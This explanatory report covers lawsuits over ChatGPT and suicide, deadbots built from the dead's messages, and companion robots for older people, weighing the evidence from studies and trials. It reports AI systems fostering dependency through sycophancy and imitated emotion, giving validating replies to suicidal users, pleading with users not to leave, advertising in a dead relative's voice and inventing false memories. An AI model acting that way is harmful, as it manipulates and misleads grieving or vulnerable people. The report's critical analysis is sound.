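Eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. The states cite suicide and violence as examples of harm, and describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of building dependency. They also object to the company's collection of children's data. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they shouldn't count as eight independent assessments of the evidence.

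OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to do so, according to Arab News' *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). That does not answer the states' allegation that the protections were worse than parents had reason to expect.

In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, because the state proceedings wouldn't resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). His decision concerned which court should hear the case and did not address the merits of the claims.

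### How many users would die anyway

ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide every day even if it had no effect on anyone.

1. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, which is about 9 per 100,000 people.
2. OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users in October 2025.
3. 800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year, or about 200 a day.

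ChatGPT has probably grown since then, and every additional 100 million users would add about 9,000 to the yearly figure. The petition in San Francisco cites OpenAI's August 2025 figure of 67.7 million weekly users in the United States. At the American suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 people a year, roughly 9,500 of those users would die by suicide annually.

These are estimates of scale. ChatGPT's users differ from the general population in age, sex and country, all of which affect suicide rates. People who tell a chatbot about their despair are also at much higher risk of suicide than people who use it for recipes.

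A recent chat with ChatGPT is not, by itself, evidence that it contributed to a death. By this calculation, about 200 of its users die each day, so many families will find recent conversations on a phone, and some will be about suicide. Not all of the 33 coordinated suits involve a death, and even 33 deaths would be less than 0.05% of 72,000.

But we can't conclude that ChatGPT is safe. Few bereaved families find a transcript, and fewer sue. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, 720 more people would die each year, but the world total would rise by only about 0.1%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. If it lowered the risk by 1%, the 720 lives saved each year would be just as hard to detect. We therefore can't use the overall number of suicides to determine whether ChatGPT's effect is good or bad, unless the effect is very large.

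### What the transcripts add

Unlike a death count, a transcript can show who raised suicide first, what the chatbot replied, whether it gave information it should have withheld, and what it did when the person hesitated. One example is Adam Raine's exchange with ChatGPT about letting his family notice. It doesn't prove that he would have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently, but another answer might have led to someone finding out. Such exchanges matter more in judging causation than the total number of messages about suicide.

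California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, not whether it was the only factor. A jury could accept that Raine had been suicidal for years and still decide that ChatGPT's replies contributed substantially to his death. It could also decide that the replies made no real difference, particularly if the full history shows that he ignored good advice and found what he wanted elsewhere.

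Transcripts leave out what happened away from the screen, such as an argument at school or a conversation with a friend. They also come almost entirely from people who came to harm. To find out whether a kind of reply is dangerous, researchers would need to compare the chats of people who died with those of similar users who expressed the same thoughts and lived. If validating replies were equally common in both groups, they would be less likely to explain the deaths. OpenAI and Google have the chats for such a study, but they would have to link them to death records while strictly protecting privacy.

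The lawsuits may make some of this evidence available sooner. Chambers notes that even companies that win can face extensive demands for their internal tests and design decisions. Families' access to the chats varies. Emma's lawyers allege that Google gives ordinary account holders complete records of their conversations with its AI but withholds them from student accounts. Her mother could watch what Emma was writing that evening only because she could log in as her daughter.

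## Deadbots in user studies and ethics

Some mourners give a dead person's messages to a program so that they can talk to an imitation of that person. The evidence about these deadbots comes mostly from interviews with a few dozen people, though researchers have argued at length about whether and how anyone should make them.

### How to make a deadbot

The simplest deadbots only retrieve text that the dead person wrote. Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, describe "Fredbot", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil made to imitate his father. It answers questions with exact quotes from his father's letters and other papers. This prevents it from attributing new statements to his father, but it also means Fredbot can't answer questions about subjects he never wrote about.

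Most newer deadbots use a language model, which writes new sentences. The maker can supply several kinds of material:

- **A written description** of the person's character, habits and relationships goes into the model's instructions, like the persona of a companion chatbot.
- **Messages, emails or letters** can go into the instructions as samples of style. With a large archive, the system can search for relevant passages before each reply, or developers can train the model further on the whole collection.
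- **Recordings and photographs** let separate programs clone the voice, read the model's text aloud in it and animate a face.

For Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025), a reporter gave the website Project December a 100-word description of a father who had died 12 years earlier and a dozen or so of his emails and letters. The bot mentioned "the Parkinson's that plagued my later years", which sounded more like a news story than like a man born in an Algiers slum in 1927. But when the reporter asked why he had been so selfish, it described a life of fighting for his share and added, "It's hard to unlearn things that kept you alive", which did sound like him. With so little material, the model must have drawn most of its wording from its general training. The same line would suit many men who grew up poor and went to war, but the reporter's memories made it sound like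 this father in particular.

### Before or after death

People can make a deadbot of themselves while they are alive. HereAfter AI, which went offline in August 2026, interviewed its customers and kept their recorded stories for their relatives. Another service, Re;memory, uses a seven-hour filming and interview session. Someone who records material for their own deadbot knows what it is for and can leave things out. Relatives who start making a deadbot after a death have to use messages that the person wrote for other reasons, often in private.

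Arranging a deadbot before death doesn't settle every question of consent. A person can use a will to authorise others to build one later, or can leave one to children who never wanted it.

The maker also chooses whether the deadbot speaks as the dead person ("I love tulips") or about them ("Jenny's favourite flower was the tulip"). Morris and Brubaker call the first "reincarnation" and the second "representation". The maker then decides whether the deadbot knows about events after the person's death. A deadbot that can discuss this year's news is better company, but its opinions on that news are guesses at what the dead person would have thought.

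### Services and prices

Project December and Séance AI offer text conversations. Dazed describes a viral advertisement for another app, 2wai, in which a grandson talks to his dead grandmother. ScienceAlert reports that simulations start at US$10. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) reports that custom video avatars can cost thousands of dollars, while Chinese start-ups have sold basic avatars that move and speak for ¥20 (about $3).

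Some companies charge a one-off fee and lose nothing if the customer stops using the deadbot after a week. Others sell subscriptions and, like companion apps, earn more from customers who can't stop. The creator of one service, You, Only Virtual, has promised "the complete and total eradication of grief", which no product could deliver and many mourners wouldn't want.

Many people make deadbots without using a specialist service. Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 Chinese users for *Remember You*, and 17 of them had made their deadbot with Doubao, a general-purpose assistant. Age limits or warnings that applied only to deadbot companies would not have covered most of these users.

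### Unfinished conversations

For *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues interviewed 10 mourners, nine of them men, who had used chatbots. One man had never been close to his father and wanted to know what his father would have said if they had talked openly. Another user talked to a chatbot that imitated her father late at night, partly because she worried about tiring her friends with the same subject. She still found talking to her friends and family more effective.

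Li and Lan's interviewees described similar uses. One woman felt guilty for having thought, while her grandmother was suffering, that death might be a relief for her. When she called the AI grandmother, she felt forgiven, although she knew it wasn't real. Another had confided in a friend, who told her that what was done was done.

The 2023 study is weaker evidence about deadbots than its reputation suggests. Scientific American presents all 10 people as users of digital ghosts, but only four (five, according to the paper's table) had set up a chatbot to simulate the dead person. The others mainly used Replika as a friend or partner, and many of them also reported comfort, so some of the benefit may come from having a patient listener, whoever it imitates. The makers of Replika and Project December helped find participants, and Xygkou and colleagues note that they met nobody who had failed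 to connect with a chatbot.

Press reports describe some of those people. *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning* (Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos, 2026) discusses the journalist Lottie Hayton, who made deadbots of both her parents. For a moment her father seemed to be in the room. But the bot didn't reassure her as she had hoped, and she felt depressed at having spent so long on "such a feeble approximation of Dad". Her mother's bot had the right face and voice but "the wrong soul". Hayton gave up the experiment and put her effort into her friendships instead.

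### Tone and facts

In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied people who hadn't already chosen to use a deadbot. At the University of Colorado Boulder, 16 adults aged 22 to 50 each described someone they had lost. They then spent about 20 minutes with each of two versions of a chatbot, one that spoke as that person and one that spoke about them, in random order. Participants typed in a Zoom chat. An operator pasted their messages into ChatGPT, checked and lightly edited GPT-4's replies, and sent them back, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time.

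Most participants found the first-person version more vivid and comforting, but one woman preferred the third-person version because it "felt less like impersonating". Another thought it was more like her grandmother, who used to talk at her in monologues.

Speaking in the third person did little to keep people at a distance. Several participants called the narrator "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it introduced itself as someone speaking about the grandparent, while nobody made the opposite mistake.

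The main finding was that tone mattered more than factual accuracy. A reply felt authentic if its wording, warmth and rhythm matched the person, even when the details were vague. One man's deadbot got his stepfather's background right, but greeted him in a way his stepfather never would have, and the man couldn't get back into the conversation after that. Other participants complained that the replies were too long, more like emails than texts.

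The experiment tested the deadbots' tone better than their factual accuracy. Manning and colleagues built the bots from participants' short descriptions, not from anything the dead had written, so the bots had few facts to draw on. Participants also often asked about things they had never known. Someone who asks what a grandfather's college years were like can tell whether the answer sounds like him, but not whether it is true.

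Most of the losses were also old. According to the paper's list of participants, 12 of the 16 deaths had happened at least three years earlier, 10 of the dead were grandparents, and nobody had lost a partner or a child. CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost, what would you want* reports that all the participants said they would use the technology again. That is encouraging, but they had volunteered for such a conversation and may have been being polite to the researchers.

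Many participants worried about dependence, more often for other people than for themselves. One woman feared that her brother, who was still asking "How could she do this to me?" months after the death, would keep questioning a deadbot because no answer would satisfy him. A single session can't show whether this would happen.

### Continuing bonds and prolonged grief

In older theories of mourning, people were expected to detach from the dead and move on. According to the continuing-bonds view, it can be healthy for mourners to keep a changed relationship with them. Spitale and Germani cite earlier work in which nearly 96% of people kept up some bond, for example through dreams or by talking at a grave. Some therapists draw on these bonds by asking mourners to write letters to the dead. Robert Neimeyer, a co-author of the 2023 study, sometimes asks a patient to imagine the dead person sitting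 beside them, healed of the pain they carried in life. A deadbot can also reply, which may help someone see an old quarrel differently.

The main worry is about people who don't recover from grief. Xygkou and colleagues write that about 10% of bereaved people develop prolonged grief disorder, in which intense yearning, numbness and a loss of identity or meaning last longer than 6 or 12 months. The psychologist Mary-Frances O'Connor describes grieving as learning that someone is gone while the brain still treats the relationship as permanent. In an unpublished study, she and her colleagues had widows and widowers track their feelings daily. At first, they felt more grief than usual when they thought of their spouse, but after two years most felt less than usual.

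A deadbot could help or hinder this learning. If a widow tells it what she never managed to say to her husband and then needs it less, it has helped her change the relationship. If she says goodnight to it every evening as she used to say goodnight to him, it may be keeping the old relationship going. She could feel better after each conversation in both cases, so we can't tell which is happening from comfort alone.

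Three of the four people in the 2023 study who had set up a simulation spent no more than 11 hours with it in total, which looks more like a farewell than a lasting dependence. Li and Lan's interviewees, by contrast, had used theirs for up to two years. One young man showed his AI grandfather new photos of their village and felt that the relationship was continuing as if his grandfather were alive. One woman called hers "a crutch", but the interviews can't show whether she was coming to need it less.

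O'Connor thinks people in the first shock of loss are most at risk, because they are often already convinced that the person who died is still present. Neimeyer is more concerned about the 7% to 10% of mourners who are persistently anxious about relationships. Both groups might want a deadbot more than most people do, so a survey could find that users grieve longer even if the deadbot had no effect on them.

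### What a trial would have to measure

A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning mourners to talk to a deadbot, write letters to the dead or talk to a supportive chatbot that doesn't imitate anyone. The third group matters because the mourners who used Replika as a friend also felt comforted.

The main outcome should be symptoms of prolonged grief, including yearning and trouble functioning in daily life, rather than mood after a chat. Researchers would have to measure these symptoms before the trial, during use and some months after access ends. A widow may yearn less while the deadbot stands in for her husband, then feel a second loss when she can no longer use it. Researchers should also record how much time participants spend with other people and any failed attempts to use the deadbot less.

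Such a trial would need many participants. Suppose that 10% of mourners develop the disorder without a deadbot and researchers want to detect a rise to 15%. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual level of statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)²

n = 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025 ≈ 680

Comparing average symptom scores would take fewer people, about 175 per group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. But averages could hide serious harm to a minority, so researchers should plan separate analyses for people with recent losses and for anxious mourners.

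Giving a deadbot to a newly bereaved person who doesn't want one would be hard to justify, so researchers could instead recruit people who already intend to make one and ask a randomly chosen half to wait six months. Nora Freya Lindemann has proposed treating deadbots for mourners as medical devices, which would mean testing their safety and benefits before wide use. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, find this too narrow as well as too restrictive, because some users have finished grieving and simply miss someone. They favour clear warnings about the risks and a ban on use by children. Their approach also needs the trials, because the warnings should be based on evidence.

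### Consent of the dead

Most people whose relatives turn them into deadbots never agreed to it. Someone might be happy for their family to read their diary but not want a program to use it to write new statements in their name. European data protection law doesn't cover the dead, and Hollanek told Polskie Radio (2025) that the industry is largely unregulated.

Living people care about what will happen to their names and secrets after they die, and we respect wills partly for that reason. This weakens the defence that deadbots can't hurt or embarrass the dead. A stronger defence is that messages belong to a relationship. A widow who rereads her husband's texts and imagines his answers wrongs nobody, and a private deadbot may seem like a more elaborate version of this. This defence is weaker if she uploads his messages to a company or lets strangers talk to the deadbot.

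Spitale and Germani would allow a deadbot only if the person explicitly chose it while alive, and would limit it to preserving what they left. This protects the dead well, but it would rule out nearly every deadbot in the user studies. It would also exclude most people who die young and suddenly, whose relatives may have the most left to say. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think companies couldn't verify such consent. They would instead have the service question anyone making a deadbot, for example about whether the dead person had ever said how they wanted to be remembered. A determined user can ignore these questions, but others may stop or leave out something private.

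Consent matters more when a deadbot speaks in public. In an Arizona court in 2025, an avatar of Chris Pelkey, who had been shot dead in a road-rage incident, forgave his killer. Pelkey's sister wrote the script because she didn't trust AI with his words. Spitale and Germani object that being killed might have changed his outlook, and that no record of his life could show how. His sister knew him well and may have been right about what he would have said. But she could have told the judge that herself, and using his face and voice made her opinion look like his testimony.

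### Advertisements in a grandmother's voice

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska invented three products to explore commercial risks. In one story, a woman called Bianca can't afford €50 a month for a deadbot of her grandmother, so she accepts a free version with advertisements. While she is cooking her grandmother's carbonara, the deadbot recommends, in her grandmother's voice, ordering a carbonara from a delivery service. Bianca feels that she has disrespected her grandmother's memory.

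Bianca could agree to the advertisements only on her own behalf. They work by using trust that her grandmother earned over a lifetime, and her grandmother gets no say. A company could argue that without advertisements only wealthier people could afford a deadbot, but it could show a banner beside the chat instead, which would bring in money without using the grandmother's voice.

Less obvious sales tactics could do more harm. O'Connor warns that mourners face more risk if a deadbot asks them not to leave. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited often made such pleas, which may be much harder to ignore in a dead mother's voice.

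### Unwanted contact

In another of the invented stories, a dying man called Henry secretly makes a deadbot and names his two adult children as its users. His daughter finds it comforting at first and then exhausting. His son ignores the invitation and keeps getting reminders, including emails from the deadbot itself. The company refuses to switch it off because Henry paid in advance for 20 years of service.

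Henry's wish deserves some weight, and dying parents have long left letters that their children didn't ask for. But children can leave those letters unread, while this deadbot keeps sending new messages. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose requiring mutual consent, from both the person imitated and the person who will talk to the deadbot. The company could send Henry's son a single invitation and wait for his answer. Henry would still have left his message, and his son wouldn't have to refuse it every week.

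Mutual consent doesn't settle disputes within a family. After fans made an avatar of the Chinese singer Qiao Renliang, his parents objected that they hadn't consented and that it "exposed scars". A private deadbot of a father could cause a similar quarrel between his children if one found it comforting and another thought it insulted him.

### False memories

One woman in Li and Lan's study showed an old photo to her AI grandmother. It replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the program had made it up.

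Users also shape what the deadbot says by leaving out family secrets and correcting replies that sound wrong. One woman said she would gradually forget her father's sternness because she didn't want him to be like that. A user who removes such traits and keeps talking to the deadbot may end up mourning someone more agreeable than the person who died.

People also do this without AI, because they rebuild the past each time they recall it, and families embellish their stories. But a brother who tells the scarf story was either there or heard it from someone, and other relatives can contradict him. The language model has no such source unless the user supplied one. The Colorado result makes this more troubling, because people judge a deadbot by whether it sounds right, and an invented memory can pass that test.

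Designers could limit a deadbot to quotations, as Ray Kurzweil did, but then it couldn't respond to most of what a mourner wants to say. A compromise would be to let it comfort people freely but mark any claim about the past that it can't trace to the dead person's own material. This would sometimes break the illusion. Kurzweil's daughter Amy and the philosopher Daniel Story argue that users don't need to believe the illusion, since people care about characters in novels without thinking they are real. This is a good answer to the charge that all deadbots deceive their users, but it doesn't cover the woman with the scarf, who knew she was talking to a program and still couldn't tell whether the event had happened.

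### Ending a deadbot

In an invented scenario, Bianca's app lets her delete her account but not the deadbot, and she wants a proper way to say goodbye. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose that companies retire a deadbot when the person who supplied the data asks, and automatically after a long period without use. They don't specify how long, but point to Google, which deletes accounts after at least two years of inactivity. With a much shorter limit, a company could delete a deadbot that someone talks to only on an anniversary.

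Spitale and Germani would give control to the dead person's heirs or estate, who could revise, pause or permanently retire the deadbot. The company would be only a custodian. Pausing is useful when relatives disagree, because it can be undone. A company could often also end one person's access without deleting the deadbot for everyone, which would have let Henry's son leave while his sister decided for herself.

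A deadbot can also shut down against the family's wishes. In 2021, OpenAI reportedly cut off Project December's access to the model behind its simulations, and the service had to suspend operations for a time. Companies can prepare for this by giving users notice and a copy of the recordings, messages and conversations, so that the family keeps what the person really said even if the deadbot stops running.

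Nobody knows whether a planned farewell makes losing access to a deadbot easier for mourners. Many participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial stayed to say goodbye to their chatbot, so many mourners would probably want to do the same. A trial could compare a last conversation with access that tapers off over several weeks, and check a few months later which group was grieving less.

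## Robots and voice companions for older people

Many people who live with a care robot are also bereaved. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied 278 older Koreans who had a Hyodol talking doll at home, and four in five of them had lost a spouse. The doll plays a grandchild rather than imitating the person who died.

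Researchers have tested care robots in dozens of randomized trials, most of them in hospitals and care homes. But public agencies now give talking robots to older people who live alone.

### What the devices do

PARO, a robotic seal, went on sale in 2004. It has sensors for touch, light, sound and temperature, according to *New York is turning into Japan by giving robots to old people* (Lodewick, 2022). It doesn't talk, so it can suit someone with dementia who can no longer follow a conversation.

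Hyodol is a soft doll about 15 inches tall. It reminds its owner to eat and take medicine, asks about mood, pain and sleep, and responds when someone pats it or holds its hand. It sends what it records to relatives and local welfare centres through an app. Older versions played recorded lines, while newer ones use a language model to hold a conversation.

ElliQ looks like a small table lamp with a tablet beside it. It starts conversations itself, using a camera and microphone to time them, then suggests a game, some music or a call to a relative. Starting the conversation could help someone who would never think of talking to a machine, but it annoyed some users. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which older people found talkative robots intrusive or patronising.

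Older people can use voice companions without a robot. The review *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* includes a study in which people aged 75 and over felt less lonely after using an Amazon smart speaker. The newest services phone the user, who only has to answer.

### Why a favourable average is not enough

Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomized studies with 2,476 participants. Fourteen of the studies involved older people with dementia or milder cognitive problems, and 13 involved children, mostly with autism. The studies used different questionnaires, so Kim and Jeon converted each result into standard deviations:

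effect = (average improvement with the robot − average improvement without it) / standard deviation

For depression, the average effect across seven studies with 620 people was 0.20 standard deviations in the robots' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.49. On the 15-point depression scale that Jung and colleagues used for Hyodol, where a standard deviation is about 4 points, that is an improvement of about 0.8 points, and the interval runs from a worsening of 0.3 points to an improvement of 2 points. Robots may well help a little, but these trials can't rule out that they have no effect.

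A care home that is thinking of buying robots faces more uncertainty than this, because the effect varies from place to place. Kim and Jeon therefore also give a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. It takes a few steps to reproduce:

1. The published interval implies that the average of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.12.
2. The true effects differ between settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.20.
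3. Together, these give √(0.12² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.23.
4. With only seven studies, the multiplier for a 95% interval is about 2.45, and 2.45 × 0.23 ≈ 0.56.
5. The prediction interval is 0.20 ± 0.56, or −0.36 to 0.76.

On the same assumptions, there is about a one in five chance that robots would have no effect on depression in a new setting, or make it worse.

Much of the average effect also comes from one trial of PARO with 61 people. Its table and abstract show scores going up, which would mean more depression and anxiety, but its conclusion reports improvement. Kim and Jeon assumed that people had improved. Without this trial, the average effect on depression falls to 0.08. Two of the seven studies also used questionnaires designed for children, which are of little use for assessing older people.

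The only statistically significant result was for the behavioural and emotional symptoms of dementia, such as agitation and anxiety. The effect size was 0.44, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.84. When Kim and Jeon left out each of the six studies in turn, the result stopped being significant in five of the six cases. Participants and staff also always knew who had a robot, which could have influenced their ratings. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support routine use of care robots.

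Their review doesn't establish whether robots reduce loneliness, because loneliness wasn't one of the seven outcomes they combined. Only two of the 34 studies took place in people's homes or communities.

### Human operators behind a robot in Tokyo

Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, ran a trial that comes closer to how agencies use robots. They recruited lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo, and randomly assigned 73 of them to either four weeks with a small talking robot called BOCCO emo or no robot. The trial was completed by 68 people, 34 in each group. Their average age was 82, and all but four were women.

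When a participant spoke to the robot, it sent the recording to a trained human operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to read aloud. Operators worked in shifts around the clock. Relatives could also send messages from their phones, and the robot delivered automatic greetings, quizzes and reminders. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day.

Loneliness scores on the long UCLA scale fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 points in the control group, a difference of 3.1 points (95% interval 0.4 to 5.9).

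When planning the trial, Murayama and Takase took a difference of 7 points as meaningful because an earlier trial of PARO had found one that large. Even the top of their own interval is below 7 points. They suggest that Japanese participants may play down their loneliness, or that robots help less at home than in care facilities. The earlier figure may also have been too high, since small trials that find an effect often overestimate it.

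The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the robot. For a month, participants had a person to answer them at any hour, while the control group had nobody. The same operators might have done as well by telephone. Murayama and Takase expect their findings to apply to automatic robots too, because users of those robots describe similar experiences. But their participants valued the human replies. One 90-year-old woman said that talking to a robot can feel mechanical, but using this one was like talking to a person. The result also fits the trial in which texting a human peer relieved loneliness better than texting a chatbot.

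SECOM, one of the companies that provided the service, paid for the trial. Its staff handed out the final questionnaires when they collected the robots, which might have led grateful participants to answer a little more positively.

### The claim that ElliQ cut loneliness by 95%

New York State's Office for the Aging has given ElliQ, a robot made by Intuition Robotics, to hundreds of older people. According to Robotics 24/7, the office and the company announced in 2023 that the robot had reduced loneliness by 95%. Fortune (2023) reported instead that 95% of users said they felt less lonely.

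Reducing loneliness by 95% is very different from having 95% of people say they feel less lonely. The Hyodol users began with an average UCLA score of 44, 24 points above the minimum of 20. Removing 95% of those 24 points would leave an average of about 21, so hardly anyone would be lonely. The Tokyo trial found no reduction close to that size. But 95% of people could say they felt less lonely even if each of them had improved only slightly.

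The second reading is much more likely. The figure comes from 107 New Yorkers who had had the robot for at least 30 days, according to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024). It probably rests on the paper's seven-question survey, which asks whether people feel less lonely with the robot. Dor Skuler, the company's chief executive, co-wrote the paper.

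There was no comparison group, so some of these users might have felt less lonely a month later even without ElliQ. The figure also excludes people who stopped using the robot in the first few weeks.

ElliQ also asked the survey questions itself, so some users may have answered out of politeness, as people did with the computers in Nass's experiment. Heyselaar couldn't reproduce that result with a desktop computer, but ElliQ has a name and a voice, which may make people more polite to it. A paper form from someone outside the company would have avoided the problem.

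Broadbent and colleagues give more detail about an earlier survey of ElliQ users in several programmes, so it is easier to interpret. Of the 278 people they approached, 173 answered, and 80% of those agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot. Those who answered had used it on more days than those who didn't. If none of the others had felt less lonely, the share would be about 50% of everyone approached. That would still be a lot of satisfied people, but it wouldn't show how much their loneliness had changed.

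In *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024), the study's lead author, Elizabeth Broadbent, says that Intuition Robotics mainly ran the study itself. She wants the next study to be a randomized trial in which half the participants use ElliQ and half use something else. The article also mentions "randomized controls", but the paper reporting the study describes none.

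Kang, Kim and Pelish, in *Interaction with ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Companion Robot among Older People* (2026), interviewed nine people who had received the robot from a local aging office. The interviewees found it helpful for loneliness but not for physical health. Two had sent it back, and privacy was one of the reasons.

ElliQ can also help in ways that loneliness scores don't measure. Fortune describes a widow who fell at home and called out. The robot heard her and phoned a neighbour, then her daughter.

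### Hyodol at home

Jung and colleagues studied 278 Koreans who used the Hyodol robot for about six months. The participants' average score on the 15-point depression scale fell from 6.7 to 5.1, and the number at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. Loneliness fell by 2.7 points on the UCLA scale.

This study had no control group either. All the participants also received home care visits and had agreed to remote mental health care. The first survey took place in winter and the second in summer or autumn, so the weather may have helped too. Some of the 92 people at high risk would probably have scored lower the second time anyway. Jung and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and call the study preliminary.

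People who started more conversations with the doll improved more, though they may have talked more because they felt better. The 14 participants whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depression didn't clearly improve. That group is too small to show that the doll can't help people with significant depression, but the result doesn't support relying on it as a treatment.

In *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*, Lee, Baek and Park (2026) followed 12 frequent users of a Hyodol doll with a language model for eight months. Four were older adults, four were middle-aged men with little money, and four had disabilities. At first the participants gave the doll short orders, such as telling it to sing. Later they greeted it, confided in it and asked how it was. Several of the middle-aged men talked to it a lot, yet their loneliness stayed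 the same or rose.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a close relationship with a robot can make people more aware of what they are missing. That is possible, but a study of four men with no comparison group can't establish it. The men complained about politics and technical faults, and their lives may simply have been going badly. The result shows that heavy use is a poor measure of success, although companies often report it as one. Robotics 24/7 repeats a figure of more than 30 interactions with ElliQ a day.

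### Weekly calls in a relative's voice

In *Wellness Calls for Older Adults Using Cloned Familiar Voices*, Noufi and Ravi (2026) tested an AI agent that phoned people aged 65 and over once a week for eight weeks. Each participant named a relative or friend, and the agent spoke in a copy of that person's voice. Like a deadbot, the agent imitated someone the user knew, but the researchers had to recruit the relatives and friends whose voices it copied.

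Noufi and Ravi enrolled 49 people, of whom 36 started the calls. All 36 stayed to the end, and they completed 284 of the 288 planned calls. Recruiting the voice donors was the main obstacle to offering the service more widely.

Loneliness didn't change significantly, and there was no control group. Participants seemed to like the voices of siblings and adult children best, but only four people heard a sibling's voice. The problems they reported concerned whose voice it was, not the agent's memory or character. Hearing a daughter's voice may make someone more willing to answer the phone, but may also remind them that she isn't calling.

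### When interest fades

A four-week trial of a new device can't show whether people will still want it in a year. In *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks* (2026), Baisch and Kolling gave 29 older people a robot dinosaur, and most used it slightly less over time. Participants also accepted the robot less in some respects at the end than at the start. This drop was larger among those with little social support, who are the people such robots are meant to help.

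Robots can also become a nuisance. In *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, Lee, Yun and Park (2024) offered a free Hyodol robot to 41 older immigrants in the United States. Six returned it within a week, mostly because they were too busy. After four months, 24 kept it and another 11 gave it back. These 11 complained most about its noises, which startled people who lived alone, and about its repetitive recorded lines, which made one woman "realize it's a robot."

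The people who kept the doll spent more hours alone, and more of them had been diagnosed with depression. This seems to conflict with the dinosaur study, in which people with little support lost interest faster. But the doll spoke Korean to people who had few chances to speak it, while the dinosaur couldn't talk. A robot may hold a lonely person's interest only if it offers something they lack.

Language models will probably reduce the repetition, but not the interruptions. They also make it more important to know what happens after the novelty wears off, because a robot that always has something new to say may keep people talking longer without making them less lonely.

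### Is it deception?

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that using robots as companions for older people is wrong even when it makes them happy. In their view, someone can benefit from a robot pet's affection only by believing, at some level, that the affection is real, so the benefit depends on a delusion. They think it is bad for people to be deluded about something as important as who cares for them, and wrong for others to encourage the delusion.

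The claim that the comfort depends on a false belief is the weakest step in the argument. In several of the studies of companion chatbots, people felt close to a program that they didn't think had feelings. Stroking something soft can also be soothing whatever one believes about it. The illusion did matter to the woman who adored Hyodol at first and then realised it was "a robot", but other users knew what the doll was and kept it.

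The argument is stronger when someone has dementia and may take PARO for a living animal. New York avoids this problem by not giving ElliQ to people with dementia, according to WAMC (2023). But researchers have mainly tested PARO on people with dementia, and a ban would take away something that may calm them. It seems better to consider what a person might do because of the mistake. Someone who thinks the robot seal is alive may worry about feeding it, whereas a confused man who believed a Meta chatbot persona was real left home to meet it and died after a fall on the way.

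Designers can also avoid some deception without losing much. When Hyodol's sensors detect its owner coming home, the robot plays a message saying that it has been waiting. Some of the Korean American users felt guilty about not playing with it enough. "Welcome home" would still be warm, without giving users a reason to feel bad about going out.

The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who watched nursing home residents tell PARO about their losses, objects that PARO cannot understand a story about a dead husband, even if the residents know it is a robot. She worries that people will get used to the appearance of being listened to, and that families and staff will feel excused from listening.

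One reply is that a robot can give people something to do together. A woman in the Korean American study said that she and her husband argued less once they had the doll, which they took to the park and placed between them on a bench. In the survey of ElliQ users, 56% said the robot helped them connect with others. These reports suggest that robots don't always isolate people, but they come from users who liked their robot, and they don't address Turkle's worry about the families.

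### Who else is listening

A companion can alert carers when someone stops eating, but to do this it has to collect a lot of information from the person's home. In *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked users of the Hyodol robot for permission to use their voice recordings, location, daily routines, sleep, pain, mood and medication records.

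The team trained a program on data from 170 users to detect depression and tested it on 45 others. Ten of the 45 had depression that needed a referral, and the program flagged nine of them. It also flagged 28 of the 35 who didn't need one. Of the 37 people flagged, 24% needed a referral, compared with 22% of the whole group, so a nurse would have learned almost nothing from a flag. Phoning all 45 people would have taken slightly longer than phoning those 37 and missed nobody.

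Better programs may do much more, and some older people would gladly accept monitoring if it let them stay in their own home. But they need to understand what they have agreed to. People in the eight-month study confided in Hyodol because it wouldn't judge them, while a system recorded every exchange. They had given informed consent to a research project, whereas ElliQ's users consent through the privacy policy and terms of service to the use of their data, which the company can share with partners. Few people read such documents carefully, and users may remember little of them months later, when the robot feels like a friend.

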